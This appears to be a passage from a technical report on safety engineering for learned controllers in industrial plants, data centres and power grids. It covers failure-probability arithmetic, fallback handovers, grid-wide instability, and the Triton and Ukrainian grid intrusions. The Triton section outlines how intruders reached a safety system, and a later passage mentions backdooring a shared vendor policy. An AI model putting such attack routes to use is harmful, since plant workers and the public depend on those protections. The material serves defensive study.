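| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety system sits idle for most of its life, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If hidden faults arise at random, the system is out of action for half the test interval on average after each one, and

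PFD ≈ ½ × rate of hidden dangerous faults × time between tests.

With 0.02 such faults a year and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.01.

Engineers may credit the ordinary control system with much less risk reduction. Unless its owner builds it to the safety standard, IEC limits its risk-reduction factor to less than 10, and engineers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. One reason for the low limit is that the control system may itself have caused the emergency. The safety consultancy Kenexis explains that under the current rules engineers may also count at most two control-system items in any one accident scenario, and that a standby controller does not count as redundancy.

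Most of the envelopes described earlier run in a PLC or a building management system, so this ceiling would apply to them however well they performed in tests. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives human operators similar credit. It typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred.

### How a learned controller can use up a safety case

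The expected frequency of accidents is

hazard frequency = demand rate × PFD.

With 0.1 demands a year and a PFD of 0.01, the hazard frequency is 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years. If a new controller causes one demand a year, the frequency rises tenfold, to one accident in 100 years, even though the safety system is unchanged.

This can happen without the controller making a mistake. Suppose disturbances in the invented hall, such as a brief loss of cooling, warm it by at least 3 °C once a year and by at least 5 °C once in ten years. At the normal 26 °C, only the larger ones reach the trip point of 31 °C, so there are 0.1 demands a year. A learned controller might save energy by running the hall at 28 °C, which is well within the limit. A 3 °C disturbance would then reach the trip point, and the demand rate would rise to one a year.

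The hall's safety case, the documented argument that its risk is acceptable, was based on the old demand rate. To get back to 0.001 accidents a year, the owner needs a PFD of 0.001. In theory, testing the system every five weeks instead of every year would achieve that. The owner could instead return to 26 °C and give up the savings. A software envelope would not help, because the disturbances do not come from bad commands.

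IEC requires owners to check the demand rate during operation against the rate they assumed in the design. This is a sensible test for a new learned controller, but it is slow, because a year with no demands is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of three a year. Counting how often the hall passes 30 °C would give an earlier warning.

The multiplication no longer works at high demand rates. With ten demands a year it would give 0.1 accidents a year, but the SIS develops only 0.02 dangerous faults a year, and there can't be more accidents than faults if staff repair each fault. Engineers therefore normally use the fault rate as the measure when there is more than one demand a year. Here that rate is 20 times the original target.

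HSE draws the same conclusion for ordinary control systems. If a control system's failures can raise the demand rate on the safety system, the safety system's designers should have taken those failures into account, and the two systems should be separate.

### Shared sensors, power and people

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the event that causes the demand does not also disable the protection. Suppose the hall's controller and its SIS share a temperature sensor, and once in 20 years the sensor starts to read 10 °C too low. The proportional controller then lets the hall warm to 36 °C while both systems read 26 °C. That fault alone causes 0.05 accidents a year, 50 times the figure in the safety case.

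IEC allows control and safety systems to share a device, but if its failure would both upset the process and disable the protection, the owner must show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. Plants most often consider sharing sensors and valves.

Duplicate parts can also fail together. If each of two sensors has a 0.01 chance of being faulty, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both are faulty is 0.0001. If one fault in 20 affects both, for example because the same technician calibrated them wrongly, the chance is about 0.0006. Different types of sensor, separate cable routes and separate maintenance procedures reduce this risk.

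Power supplies need similar care. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as disconnecting equipment, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which depends heavily on electricity and other utilities. The hall's breaker can be designed to open if its control power fails. But an emergency cooler stops working when it loses power, and the servers keep producing heat if they have batteries.

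Networks and engineering workstations are harder to separate, because engineers need some way to program the safety system. If a workstation can reach both the control system and the safety system, an intruder who takes it over can change both.

### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware known as Triton. E&E News identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. Hart Energy notes that the US indictment does not name the plant.

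The indictment dates the intrusion into the company's business network to May 2017. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that the intruders were there at least a year before they reached the safety system. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that they used stolen credentials and the server that archived plant data to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers.

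These controllers had a physical key switch and accepted new programs only when the key was set to "program". Staff had left the key in that position on some of them. In June the intruders installed an early version of Triton on one controller, and within minutes the safety system shut down part of the plant. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

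On the evening of August 4, the safety system shut down part of the plant again. The control-room engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators found the malware, which had reached at least six controllers, all with their keys set to "program". The plant stayed down for more than a week. The intruders later returned to a file server to find out how the company had responded.

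According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The controllers' fail-safe design therefore worked only because the attackers had made mistakes.

What the attackers meant to do next is uncertain. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed Triton to disable the safety system while it appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The indictment accuses an employee of a Russian defence research institute, and no court has tested the allegation. The CyberWire (2019) reports a talk by the security analyst Joe Slowik, who listed three possible uses of the access: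 making safe conditions look unsafe, making unsafe conditions look safe, or tripping the plant.

PFD figures do not cover an attack like this, because they describe faults that arise independently of demands. An attacker can first disable the protection, which raises the PFD from 0.01 to 1, and then cause the demand. The plant had a separate safety system, but the workstation connected it to everything else. Jeffries and colleagues blame poor separation of the safety network and the practice of leaving controllers open to programming. A learned controller could make such separation harder, because it needs a steady supply of plant data and may add connections to the kind of server the intruders used.

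The FBI recommends an isolated safety network, workstations that connect to nothing else, one-way gateways for any data that leaves, and an alarm whenever a key is set to "program". Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that no one can reprogram remotely, such as pressure relief valves and logic built from electrical relays. In the invented hall, a mechanical thermostat that opens the servers' breaker would serve the same purpose. The June shutdown suggests that when a safety system trips for no apparent reason, engineers should consider whether an attack is the cause.

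### When predictive control meets a safety trip

For *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020), Tantawy, Erradi and colleagues built a test bed around a simulated chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. The safety system had its own sensors and shutdown valves. It sent data to the control system but received none back, and the operators' screens had no direct connection to it.

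If the coolant valve closed, the reactor passed its design temperature after 14 minutes. The safety function responded to high temperature by closing the reactor's inlet and outlet, and the hazard study listed no other independent protection against this event, which could kill ten or more people. But the simulation also classed a fully isolated reactor with no coolant as hazardous, so if the coolant valve stayed closed, the safety function might work as specified and still leave the process in danger because its specification was wrong.

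A trip also changes the plant whose behavior a model-predictive controller predicts. Suppose the invented hall's SIS starts a separate 6-unit emergency cooler instead of disconnecting the servers. The heat load is 10 units, so a controller that corrects its prediction errors gradually cuts its own cooling to 4 units. When staff switch off the emergency cooler, the hall is 6 units short of cooling and warms by 3 °C before the controller's next decision five minutes later. If the hall was at 28 °C, it reaches the 31 °C trip point and creates a second demand on the SIS.

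There is little research on how the controller and the safety system interact. Tantawy and colleagues describe one earlier study, which simulated a reactor that breaks down methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. In the simulation, the MPC controller had a specific action to take when a large disturbance in the feed activated the safety system. In the hall, a one-way signal from the safety system could similarly prompt the controller to include the emergency cooler in its model, but the safety system must work whether or not the controller responds.

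### Protective relays and load shedding

Power grids have their own independent protection. A protective relay measures current and voltage at a line, transformer or generator and opens a breaker when it detects a fault, usually within a fraction of a second. Under-frequency load shedding protects the grid as a whole. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow and the grid's frequency falls. Relays then disconnect groups of customers in stages, starting, for example, at 49 Hz on a 50 Hz grid.

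This has to be automatic. Suppose a grid's rotating machines store enough energy to supply its full load for five seconds, and it suddenly loses 10 percent of its generation. The frequency at first falls by

50 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.5 Hz per second,

and would reach 49 Hz in about two seconds if nothing else responded.

Neither relays nor load shedding can detect every dangerous state a learned controller could create. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 100 units and a controller loads each to 70, both relays measure a normal current. If one line fails, the other has to carry 140 units, and its relay disconnects it too. Load shedding responds only to frequency, so it does not act on an overloaded line or a low local voltage while total generation matches total demand. Slow damage, such as transformer ageing, can also occur without triggering any relay.

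Relays are themselves a target, since many are now networked computers. In a 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, malware opened breakers at a transmission site and then tried, but failed, to disable protective relays. Slowik thinks the attackers expected staff to hurry to restore power and wanted them to reconnect a line that had lost its protection, The CyberWire reported.

### Machine learning inside a safety function

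So far the safety system has been conventional, and only the controller above it has used learning. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2024), two international standards bodies, covers this arrangement and the use of AI inside the safety function. They are also preparing a more detailed series, TS 22440, for engineers who build AI into safety functions. Its volume of examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

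The best argument for machine learning is that some hazards have no simple threshold. No single measurement shows that a person has stepped into a machine's path, for example, but a trained network may recognise it from a camera image. A network might also detect a dangerous combination of temperatures and flows while each is still within its limit.

One argument against using a neural network in the safety system is that its mistakes are systematic. The IEC distinguishes systematic failures, such as design errors, from random hardware failures, and engineers can predict rates only for the random ones. A network gives the same wrong answer whenever the same readings recur, and so does a second copy of it. A safety network trained on the same records as the controller may also fail in the same unusual conditions. Real emergencies are rare in training data, and it is hard to produce the evidence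 that a safety function requires. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

A compromise is to let a learned detector trip the plant but never prevent or delay a trip by the conventional system. If the detector misses a hazard, the original protection is still in place. The main drawback is false alarms. A detector that checks the hall once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, so even one false alarm per 100,000 decisions would disconnect the servers about five times a year. An attacker could also cause these trips by falsifying the detector's inputs. The detector may still be worthwhile where it covers a hazard that nothing else can measure. Where a conventional function already covers the hazard, that function should be credited with all the claimed risk reduction until someone can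 demonstrate the detector's own PFD.

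## Returning to conventional or manual control

When a monitor, an operator or a broken connection takes a learned controller out of service, the fallback controller or a person must run the plant from whatever state it is in. The effects of the switch can last for hours, so Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every change between BCOOLER and the hand-written rules.

### The steps of a handover

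1. An alarm, a lost connection, an operator's decision or a suspected intrusion triggers the handover.
2. The local control system either holds the learned controller's last command for a while or discards it.
3. The fallback controller reads the plant's present state and calculates its own command.
4. The equipment moves from the old command to the new one, gradually if there is time.
5. Operators or software confirm that the plant has settled.

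The trigger determines how far the fallback can rely on the last command and on the sensor readings.

| Trigger | Last command | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's decision, plant running normally | Use as the starting point | Trust |
| Lost connection | Hold for a limited time | Trust local sensors |
| Alarm at a plant limit | Discard | Check against a second sensor |
| Suspected intrusion | Discard | Trust only sensors outside the affected network |

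Holding a command is safe only while conditions stay the same. If the hypothetical data hall holds its cooling at 10 units and the heat load rises to 13, the temperature climbs from 26 °C to the 32 °C limit in 20 minutes. Old readings need a time limit too. BCOOLER filled short gaps in its data with earlier measurements, but only with those taken within a set period.

A suspected intrusion is the hardest trigger to judge. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems*, a 2022 paper, suggests treating a large difference between the learned controller's command and the fallback's as a warning sign. In a cooling plant this could cause many false alarms, because BCOOLER's choices often differed considerably from the rules' while it was saving energy.

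Researchers at KTH in Stockholm have trained a program to respond to intrusions without waiting for a person. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the program counts network packets and decides whether to reset a supervisory computer or the control of a water tank. A reset renews the machine's credentials but can briefly interrupt the process, so a plant that used such a program would need its fallback running before each reset.

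### Avoiding a jump in commands

Suppose the learned controller has been saving energy by holding the invented hall at 28 °C, with a heat load and a cooling command of 10 units each. The fallback proportional controller commands 10 + 2 × (reading − 26) units. At 28 °C that is 14 units, so cooling jumps to its maximum at handover. In a real plant, such a jump could start several pumps and fans at once and disturb other equipment on the same water supply.

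Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by adjusting the constant in the fallback's formula. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the rule

b = m − K × e,

where b is the new constant, m the command in force at the handover, K the controller's gain and e the error. For the hall, b = 10 − 2 × 2 = 6, and the fallback's first command is 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 units, the same as before.

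If the constant were left at 6, the hall would stay at 28 °C, so the software has to raise the constant back towards 10. If it rises by half a unit a minute, cooling peaks at about 12 units, and the hall is within 0.1 °C of its normal temperature after about 20 minutes. In a PID controller, the accumulated-error term makes this adjustment automatically.

PLCs already have this feature. According to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, the company's standard PID instruction tracks the manual command and starts from it when the loop returns to automatic. Engineers still have to make the fallback track the learned controller's command in the same way. Some systems can also reset the target to the current measurement. In the hall, that would make 28 °C the new target until someone noticed.

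A smooth transfer is dangerous if the last command was harmful. Suppose a faulty learned controller has cut cooling to zero and the hall is at 29 °C when the fallback, already running on standby, takes over. Bumpless transfer sets the constant to −6, so the fallback's first command is also zero. Even if the constant rises by half a unit a minute, the hall passes 32 °C after six minutes. Without bumpless transfer, the fallback would command full cooling at once, and the temperature would start to fall. Google's 2018 system also transferred control gradually during failovers, and such a design needs an exception for emergencies.

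The last step is to keep the fallback running for a minimum time, so that control does not pass back and forth between it and the learned controller. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) simulated a learned controller that destabilised the plant. With a minimum of one time step on the fallback, the plant oscillated, but with a minimum of 30 steps it stabilised after a single switch.

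### Why the moment is dangerous

A learned controller may leave the plant in a state that the old rules were not tuned to handle. At one BCOOLER site, the rules always used the same condenser-water temperature, while BCOOLER usually chose lower ones, which shifted work from the chillers to the cooling towers. A handover therefore changes the load on several machines at once. The learned controller may also have been compensating for a fault, as BCOOLER did with its miscalibrated sensor, and the rules will not correct for it.

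A fallback that has been idle for months may be out of date and could fail on its first command. During the BCOOLER trials, engineers repeatedly changed the software that passed commands to the equipment, but the rule-based controller ran every other day, so any incompatibility would have shown up quickly.

Conventional operation has its own risks. In November 2025, staff and contractors at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode without following the procedure. The cooling system could not cope, and the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, according to Carrier Management (2025). The site, which hosts the exchange operator CME Group, was down for about 10 hours. The roughly 20-year-old facility had not automated some critical functions, and industry executives blamed the lack of automatic controls that could override human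 mistakes. Staff could make the same kind of mistake when they take over from a learned controller in a hurry.

### Six minutes in the data hall

With no cooling and a load of 10 units, the hypothetical hall reaches its temperature limit in six minutes, but an operator has less time than that to act. Suppose an alarm sounds when the hall is 1 °C above normal, and backup cooling takes three minutes to start.

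| Situation | Time to reach 32 °C | Time left for a person to act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature 26 °C, load 10 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Normal temperature 26 °C, load 13 | 4.6 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Normal temperature 28 °C, load 10 | 4 minutes | None |
| As in the top row, but software halves the load at the alarm | 11 minutes | 7 minutes |

An operator would have two minutes to notice the alarm, work out what had failed and start the right equipment. If the hall also has a safety system that disconnects the servers at 31 °C, the operator has only one minute before it trips. A learned controller that saves energy by running the hall at 28 °C leaves no time. The backup cooling therefore has to start automatically. Automatically cutting the computing load gives people more time than a faster alarm could.

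Real data halls vary widely in how quickly they heat up without cooling. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder estimate that a hall could easily warm by 5 °C a minute or more at first. In one of their simulations, a densely loaded room became too hot everywhere after about five minutes. In another, the chiller took 12 minutes to restart after a power cut, and the room was too hot until about 17 minutes after the cut. They recommend backup power for fans and pumps, spare cooling capacity, stored cold water and equipment that restarts quickly.

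By contrast, *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021) reports that about two hours passed between the start of a cooling failure at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2021 and the automatic shutdown of servers. Staff repaired the cooling an hour and a half later. Even with that much time, software rather than a person protected the equipment.

### Skill loss and two manual recoveries

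The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who only watch a process gradually lose the skill of running it. She added that automation leaves them with the hardest cases, because they take over mainly when something has gone wrong. Much of the research on takeover time comes from driving simulators, where people often need several seconds to resume control. A plant operator may need far longer, because the cause of the trouble could lie in any of dozens of machines.

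Two cyberattacks show what manual recovery can achieve. Neither involved a learned controller.

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, disabled communication devices at substations and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* concludes that the intruders were trying to hinder restoration. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026). Restoring the computer systems took months.

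In March 2019, ransomware locked thousands of computers at the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. Most factories could keep running at first because production did not depend directly on the company's office network, but they had lost their customer lists and order books. Two days after the attack, the worst-hit division was running at about half capacity, and Norsk Hydro (2019) reported no safety incidents. A week later, that division was approaching normal production.

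Norsk Hydro spokesman Halvor Molland says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that some of the company's machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back to help. Molland considers headlines about pensioners saving the company exaggerated, but he concludes that Norsk Hydro had automated some factories too much and that some machines should have manual controls again.

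Both recoveries took place after production or supply had stopped. A disconnected substation stays disconnected until a crew arrives, whereas a hall without cooling keeps getting hotter. The two cases are good evidence that manual control can restore a service within hours or days, but they don't show that people can prevent damage within minutes.

### Keeping the fallback usable

The most direct way to test a fallback is to run the plant on it regularly. This gives up little of the learned controller's energy saving. If the controller saves 13 percent, using conventional control one day a week reduces the average saving to about 11 percent, and one day a month reduces it to 12.6 percent. The test days should cover every season and operating mode, since a fallback that works in July may fail when the plant changes over for winter.

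Drills have to include the loss of tools that people normally use. In Ukraine, the attackers also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages. Norsk Hydro had practised for a cyberattack, but had not imagined one on the scale of the one it suffered. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) recommends rehearsing how to cut off remote access and separate the control system from other networks. It also advises involving operations staff in planning restoration and keeping enough spare communication devices. CISA advises owners to plan even for a control system that is actively working against the safe operation of the process.

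A drill should also time each step with the staff who would actually be on site. If the only technician who can start a chiller by hand is an hour away at night, the plant effectively has no manual control of that chiller then. CyrusOne had outsourced facility operations at about 50 data centres, and some prospective customers went elsewhere partly because they wanted more in-house staff on site for emergencies. Published accounts do not establish whether outsourcing contributed to the Aurora failure.

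The fallback must work without the vendor's cloud. Its program, settings, passwords and instructions need to be on site, and the simplest check is to disconnect the outside link during a drill. Paper copies can be enough. A Norsk Hydro plant in Belgium carried on almost as normal because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday.

### Switching the learned controller back on

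After an ordinary fault, engineers can find the cause, correct it and return control once the plant is steady. After an intrusion, they also have to establish that nobody can still alter the controller. Hydro checked and cleaned every computer and server in the company, and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. For a learned controller, reasonable conditions for returning to service would be:

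1. Investigators know how the intruder got in, and staff have closed that route and replaced the passwords and keys.
2. Engineers have restored the controller's software, weights, cost function and limits from copies made before the intrusion.
3. They have checked the sensors against separate instruments and removed suspect records from the training data.
4. The controller has run for a trial period without control of the equipment, while engineers compared its proposals with the fallback's commands.
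5. A named person on site approves the return, and the controller gets back a few machines at a time.

The restored copy may have to be old. The intruders in Ukraine had access for more than six months before the blackout, and those at Norsk Hydro for about three. A controller that retrains every day could have learned from altered data throughout such a period, and its recent backups would reflect that training. Replacing the data is slow, since BCOOLER collected only about 300 training examples a day. If engineers discarded six months of records, a similar controller would need another six months of operation to collect as many. The owner might have to restart with an older, less efficient version or stay on conventional control for longer than it had planned for in any drill.

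## Instability when many learned controllers share a grid

The protections described so far cover one site at a time. On a power grid, the commands of many sites add up, so controllers that each keep their own plant safe can together push the grid out of balance. This can happen when they respond to the same price, frequency or voltage, when they run copies of one vendor's policy, or when each keeps adapting to what the others do.

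Suppose a thousand copies of the invented data hall save money by cutting their cooling from 10 units to 7 during a ten-minute price spike. Each hall warms from 26 to 29 °C, below its 32 °C limit. When the price falls, they all cool at the maximum of 14 units for seven and a half minutes to get back to 26 °C. Every hall stays within its limits, but their combined cooling jumps from 7,000 units to 14,000 when the spike ends.

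### A shared price

In a simple model, N sites respond to one electricity price. For each unit that the price is above normal, every site cuts its demand by k megawatts. The next price then moves by a units for each megawatt of change in total demand. If the price starts 10 units too high, the sites cut 10 × N × k megawatts, which puts the next price 10 × a × N × k units below normal. So

next deviation = −aNk × present deviation.

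The minus sign makes the price alternate between above and below normal. The swings die out only if aNk is less than 1. The table uses a = 0.02 and k = 1.

| Sites | aNk | Price deviation in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3 | Dies out quickly |
| 49 | 0.98 | 10, −9.8, 9.6, −9.4 | Dies out slowly |
| 50 | 1.00 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | Never dies out |
| 60 | 1.20 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | Grows |

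With 49 sites, the swings take 34 rounds to halve, or nearly three hours if the price changes every five minutes. Adding a fiftieth site with an identical controller makes the swings permanent. With 60 sites, the swings grow until the sites have no more demand to shift.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter analysed a more general version in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011). Passing wholesale prices straight to consumers creates a feedback loop that can become unstable when consumers respond to price more strongly than producers do. In the simple model, the ratio of the two responses is aNk.

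### Delay, random timing and smaller responses

Changing how the sites respond changes how many of them the grid can tolerate.

| How the sites respond | Largest number for which swings die out |
|---|---|
| All at once, with k = 1 | 49 |
| All at once, with k = 0.5 | 99 |
| All at once, but one round late | 49, and swings take twice as long to fade |
| A random half update each round, while the rest keep their previous demand | 149 |
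| As in the row above, but using a price that is one round old | 99 |

Random timing works because the sites' responses partly cancel. With 50 sites and a price 10 units too high, half of them cut a total of 250 megawatts, and the next price is only 5 units too low. In the following round, the cuts some sites keep and the increases others make balance on average, and the price returns to normal. The benefit is smaller when sites respond to old prices.

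The sites must choose their timing independently. If all copies of a policy used the same random-number seed, they would update in the same rounds, and the limit would fall back to 49.

### When prices anticipate the response

The simple model assumes that the price changes only after the sites have acted. Suppose the loss of a power station raises the price by a lasting 10 units. With 50 sites, the price alternates between 10 units above normal and normal. If the sites had submitted in advance how much they would buy at each price, the price could have gone straight to 10 ÷ (1 + aNk) = 5 units above normal without swinging.

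Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 German households, half of them with an electric car that charges when electricity is cheapest. The 50 cars draw 550 kilowatts when they charge together, while the households' usual peak was 143 kilowatts. With prices fixed in advance, the peak rose by 260 percent, after an adjustment for the extra electricity used. When prices responded to charging across the country, it rose by only 5 percent.

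Hirth reviewed 38 earlier simulations, and 34 of them used prices that charging could not affect, so those 34 probably overstate the problem. But Hirth's own result assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers will respond, and anecdotal evidence suggests that they don't yet. A national price also doesn't protect a street with unusually many electric cars. Five of the six field studies in the review found a new local peak under at least one tariff. *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025), one of those five, describes a demonstration in the United Kingdom.

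### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Frequency can synchronise equipment much faster than price can. Döring explains that German rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, as it can during a power surplus. This mattered little while there was hardly any solar power.

As solar power grew, the capacity set to switch off reached the equivalent of 9 to 13 large power plants, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi). The European reserve could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts. A modest surplus of power could therefore have become a severe shortage almost instantly, even with every inverter following the rule.

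FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that refitting the solar installations would cost €65 million to €175 million. The government ordered the work in July 2012 and allowed three years, but it fell behind schedule because so many grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to take part. pv magazine reported on the refitting of 200,000 installations in *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). pv Europe reports that the refitted systems now switch off at different frequencies and that newer systems reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises.

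Engineers could find the 50.2 Hz threshold by reading the rule, but a trained policy might contain a similar threshold that isn't documented anywhere. Every copy of the policy would share it.

### Data centres in Virginia

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid in Virginia without warning. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes the loss to a failed lightning arrestor on a power line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared them all correctly.

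Many of the data centres had a control that counted voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, it switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected the site by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected then and stayed off for hours. The grid's frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but its voltage reached 7 percent above nominal, and operators had to lower it.

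In July 2026, the same region lost more than twice as much load. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports that data centres dropped 2,970 megawatts after a line failed. That loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, and operators took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit.

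In the 2024 event, many sites responded to the same signal. In 2026 there was also feedback, because the first sites' response changed the voltage that the others were monitoring. NERC and PJM attribute the disconnections to conventional protection and backup-power controls, not to learned ones.

### Controllers that adapt to each other

Each learned controller's environment includes the other sites, and that environment changes whenever they retrain. Suppose 40 sites in the price model each have k = 1, so aNk is 0.8 and swings die out. If every site retrains on new data and then responds 30 percent more strongly, aNk rises to 1.04 and swings grow, even though nobody has added a site or changed the pricing rule. Testing one new version against recorded prices would not reveal this, because those prices don't change in response to the controller's actions.

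*Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) describes a similar problem with batteries. Agents trained separately learn to charge when the local voltage is high and discharge when it is low, and together they overcorrect. If the voltage is 2 percent too high and two batteries each correct the whole error, the voltage becomes 2 percent too low, and both batteries reverse. With three batteries, the error would double at every step.

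Sharing readings may help controllers keep the grid stable. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a simulated design with 10 generators, in which each agent gets data from the neighbours that affect it most because its own readings miss much of their influence.

These simulations are small compared with a real fleet. The standard voltage-control tests in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) have 6, 22 and 38 solar inverters on grids of 33, 141 and 322 buses, respectively. By comparison, Germany had to refit hundreds of thousands of installations.

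Work on flexible cooling has mostly studied single plants. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) used a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer, which has about 10,000 separately cooled groups of servers. Training with shared information converged poorly, so the researchers trained independent agents for the cooling towers and the server groups. Heat links the two only weakly, so independent agents may do less harm there than among sites on one grid.

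In *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a price-responsive cooling controller for one data centre. It almost eliminated temperature violations and cut the extra cost of caution by about 13.7 percentage points compared with a worst-case MPC controller. The data centre's demand did not affect the price, so the simulation does not show what would happen if hundreds of data centres used the same controller.

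No learned controllers are known to have destabilised a grid in any of these ways. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes AI trading agents that copy each other in energy markets, but only as a hypothetical scenario. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring because so few learned controllers act directly on grids so far.

### Accident or attack

Neither Virginia event involved a known attacker, but an attacker could try to cause a similar swing by targeting something the sites share. In the price model, a false price 10 units too high would make 40 sites drop 400 megawatts at once. A harmful update from a shared vendor, or a backdoor in the vendor's policy, could affect as many sites. Misleading a single building's policy requires access to that building's readings and changes only that building's load.

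An attacker might not need to falsify anything to cause instability. Ehsan lists replayed messages and blocked communications among the common attacks on distributed control, and either can leave sites acting on old data. In the price model, 120 sites that update at random are stable with current prices but unstable with prices one round old.

A vendor's honest mistake could cause the same sudden change in demand as a malicious update. To tell them apart, investigators would need protected records of the signals each site received and the software version it was running. Releasing updates to a few sites at a time limits the damage from either, though an instability that appears only above a certain number of sites could still go unnoticed in the early stages.

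### Keeping sites from moving together

Random delays and smaller responses are inexpensive and suit price signals, where a delay of a few minutes rarely matters. They are less suitable in a frequency emergency, when the grid needs a response within seconds. Each site should generate its own delay, because an intruder in the vendor's cloud could otherwise remove every delay at once.

**Ramp limits** make each change gradual. NERC recommends them for reconnecting large loads, since a sudden return can be as disruptive as a sudden loss. Reconnecting 1,500 megawatts over an hour, for example, would add 25 megawatts a minute. Ramp limits make swings slower and smaller but do not necessarily stop them.

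Diversity in thresholds, vendors and training data makes identical responses less likely. An article in POWER Magazine argues that data-centre companies instead copied reference designs from campus to campus, and so built sites that disconnect together. Different controllers can still act alike if they use the same information. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that this can happen where large customers rely on common forecasts of peak demand.

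A central coordinator can deliberately spread out the controllers' responses. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) notes that the most successful schemes for managing demand typically have a central agent, often the utility, that uses prices to guide customers. However, the coordinator also gives attackers another shared target.

**Joint simulation** tests many controllers together, with prices and voltages that respond to what the sites do. It needs realistic models of cooling demand, but public data are scarce. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model with measurements from one supercomputer. The model's average error was 24 kilowatts, compared with 96 kilowatts for the common assumption that cooling power is a fixed share of computing power. That assumption also implies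 a perfect correlation between cooling and computing power, but the measured correlation was 0.22. A simulation based on a fixed share could therefore get the timing of the combined load badly wrong.

Interconnection rules can require ride-through, meaning that sites must stay connected during brief disturbances. Texas adopted such rules for large computing sites in July 2026. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says they took effect on August 1 and exempt some older sites, which may have to reduce their demand at times instead. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost of compliance at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Large customers dispute ERCOT's authority to impose the rules. Data-centre companies had sought looser voltage requirements for cooling equipment,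 or possibly an exemption from some of them, according to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026).

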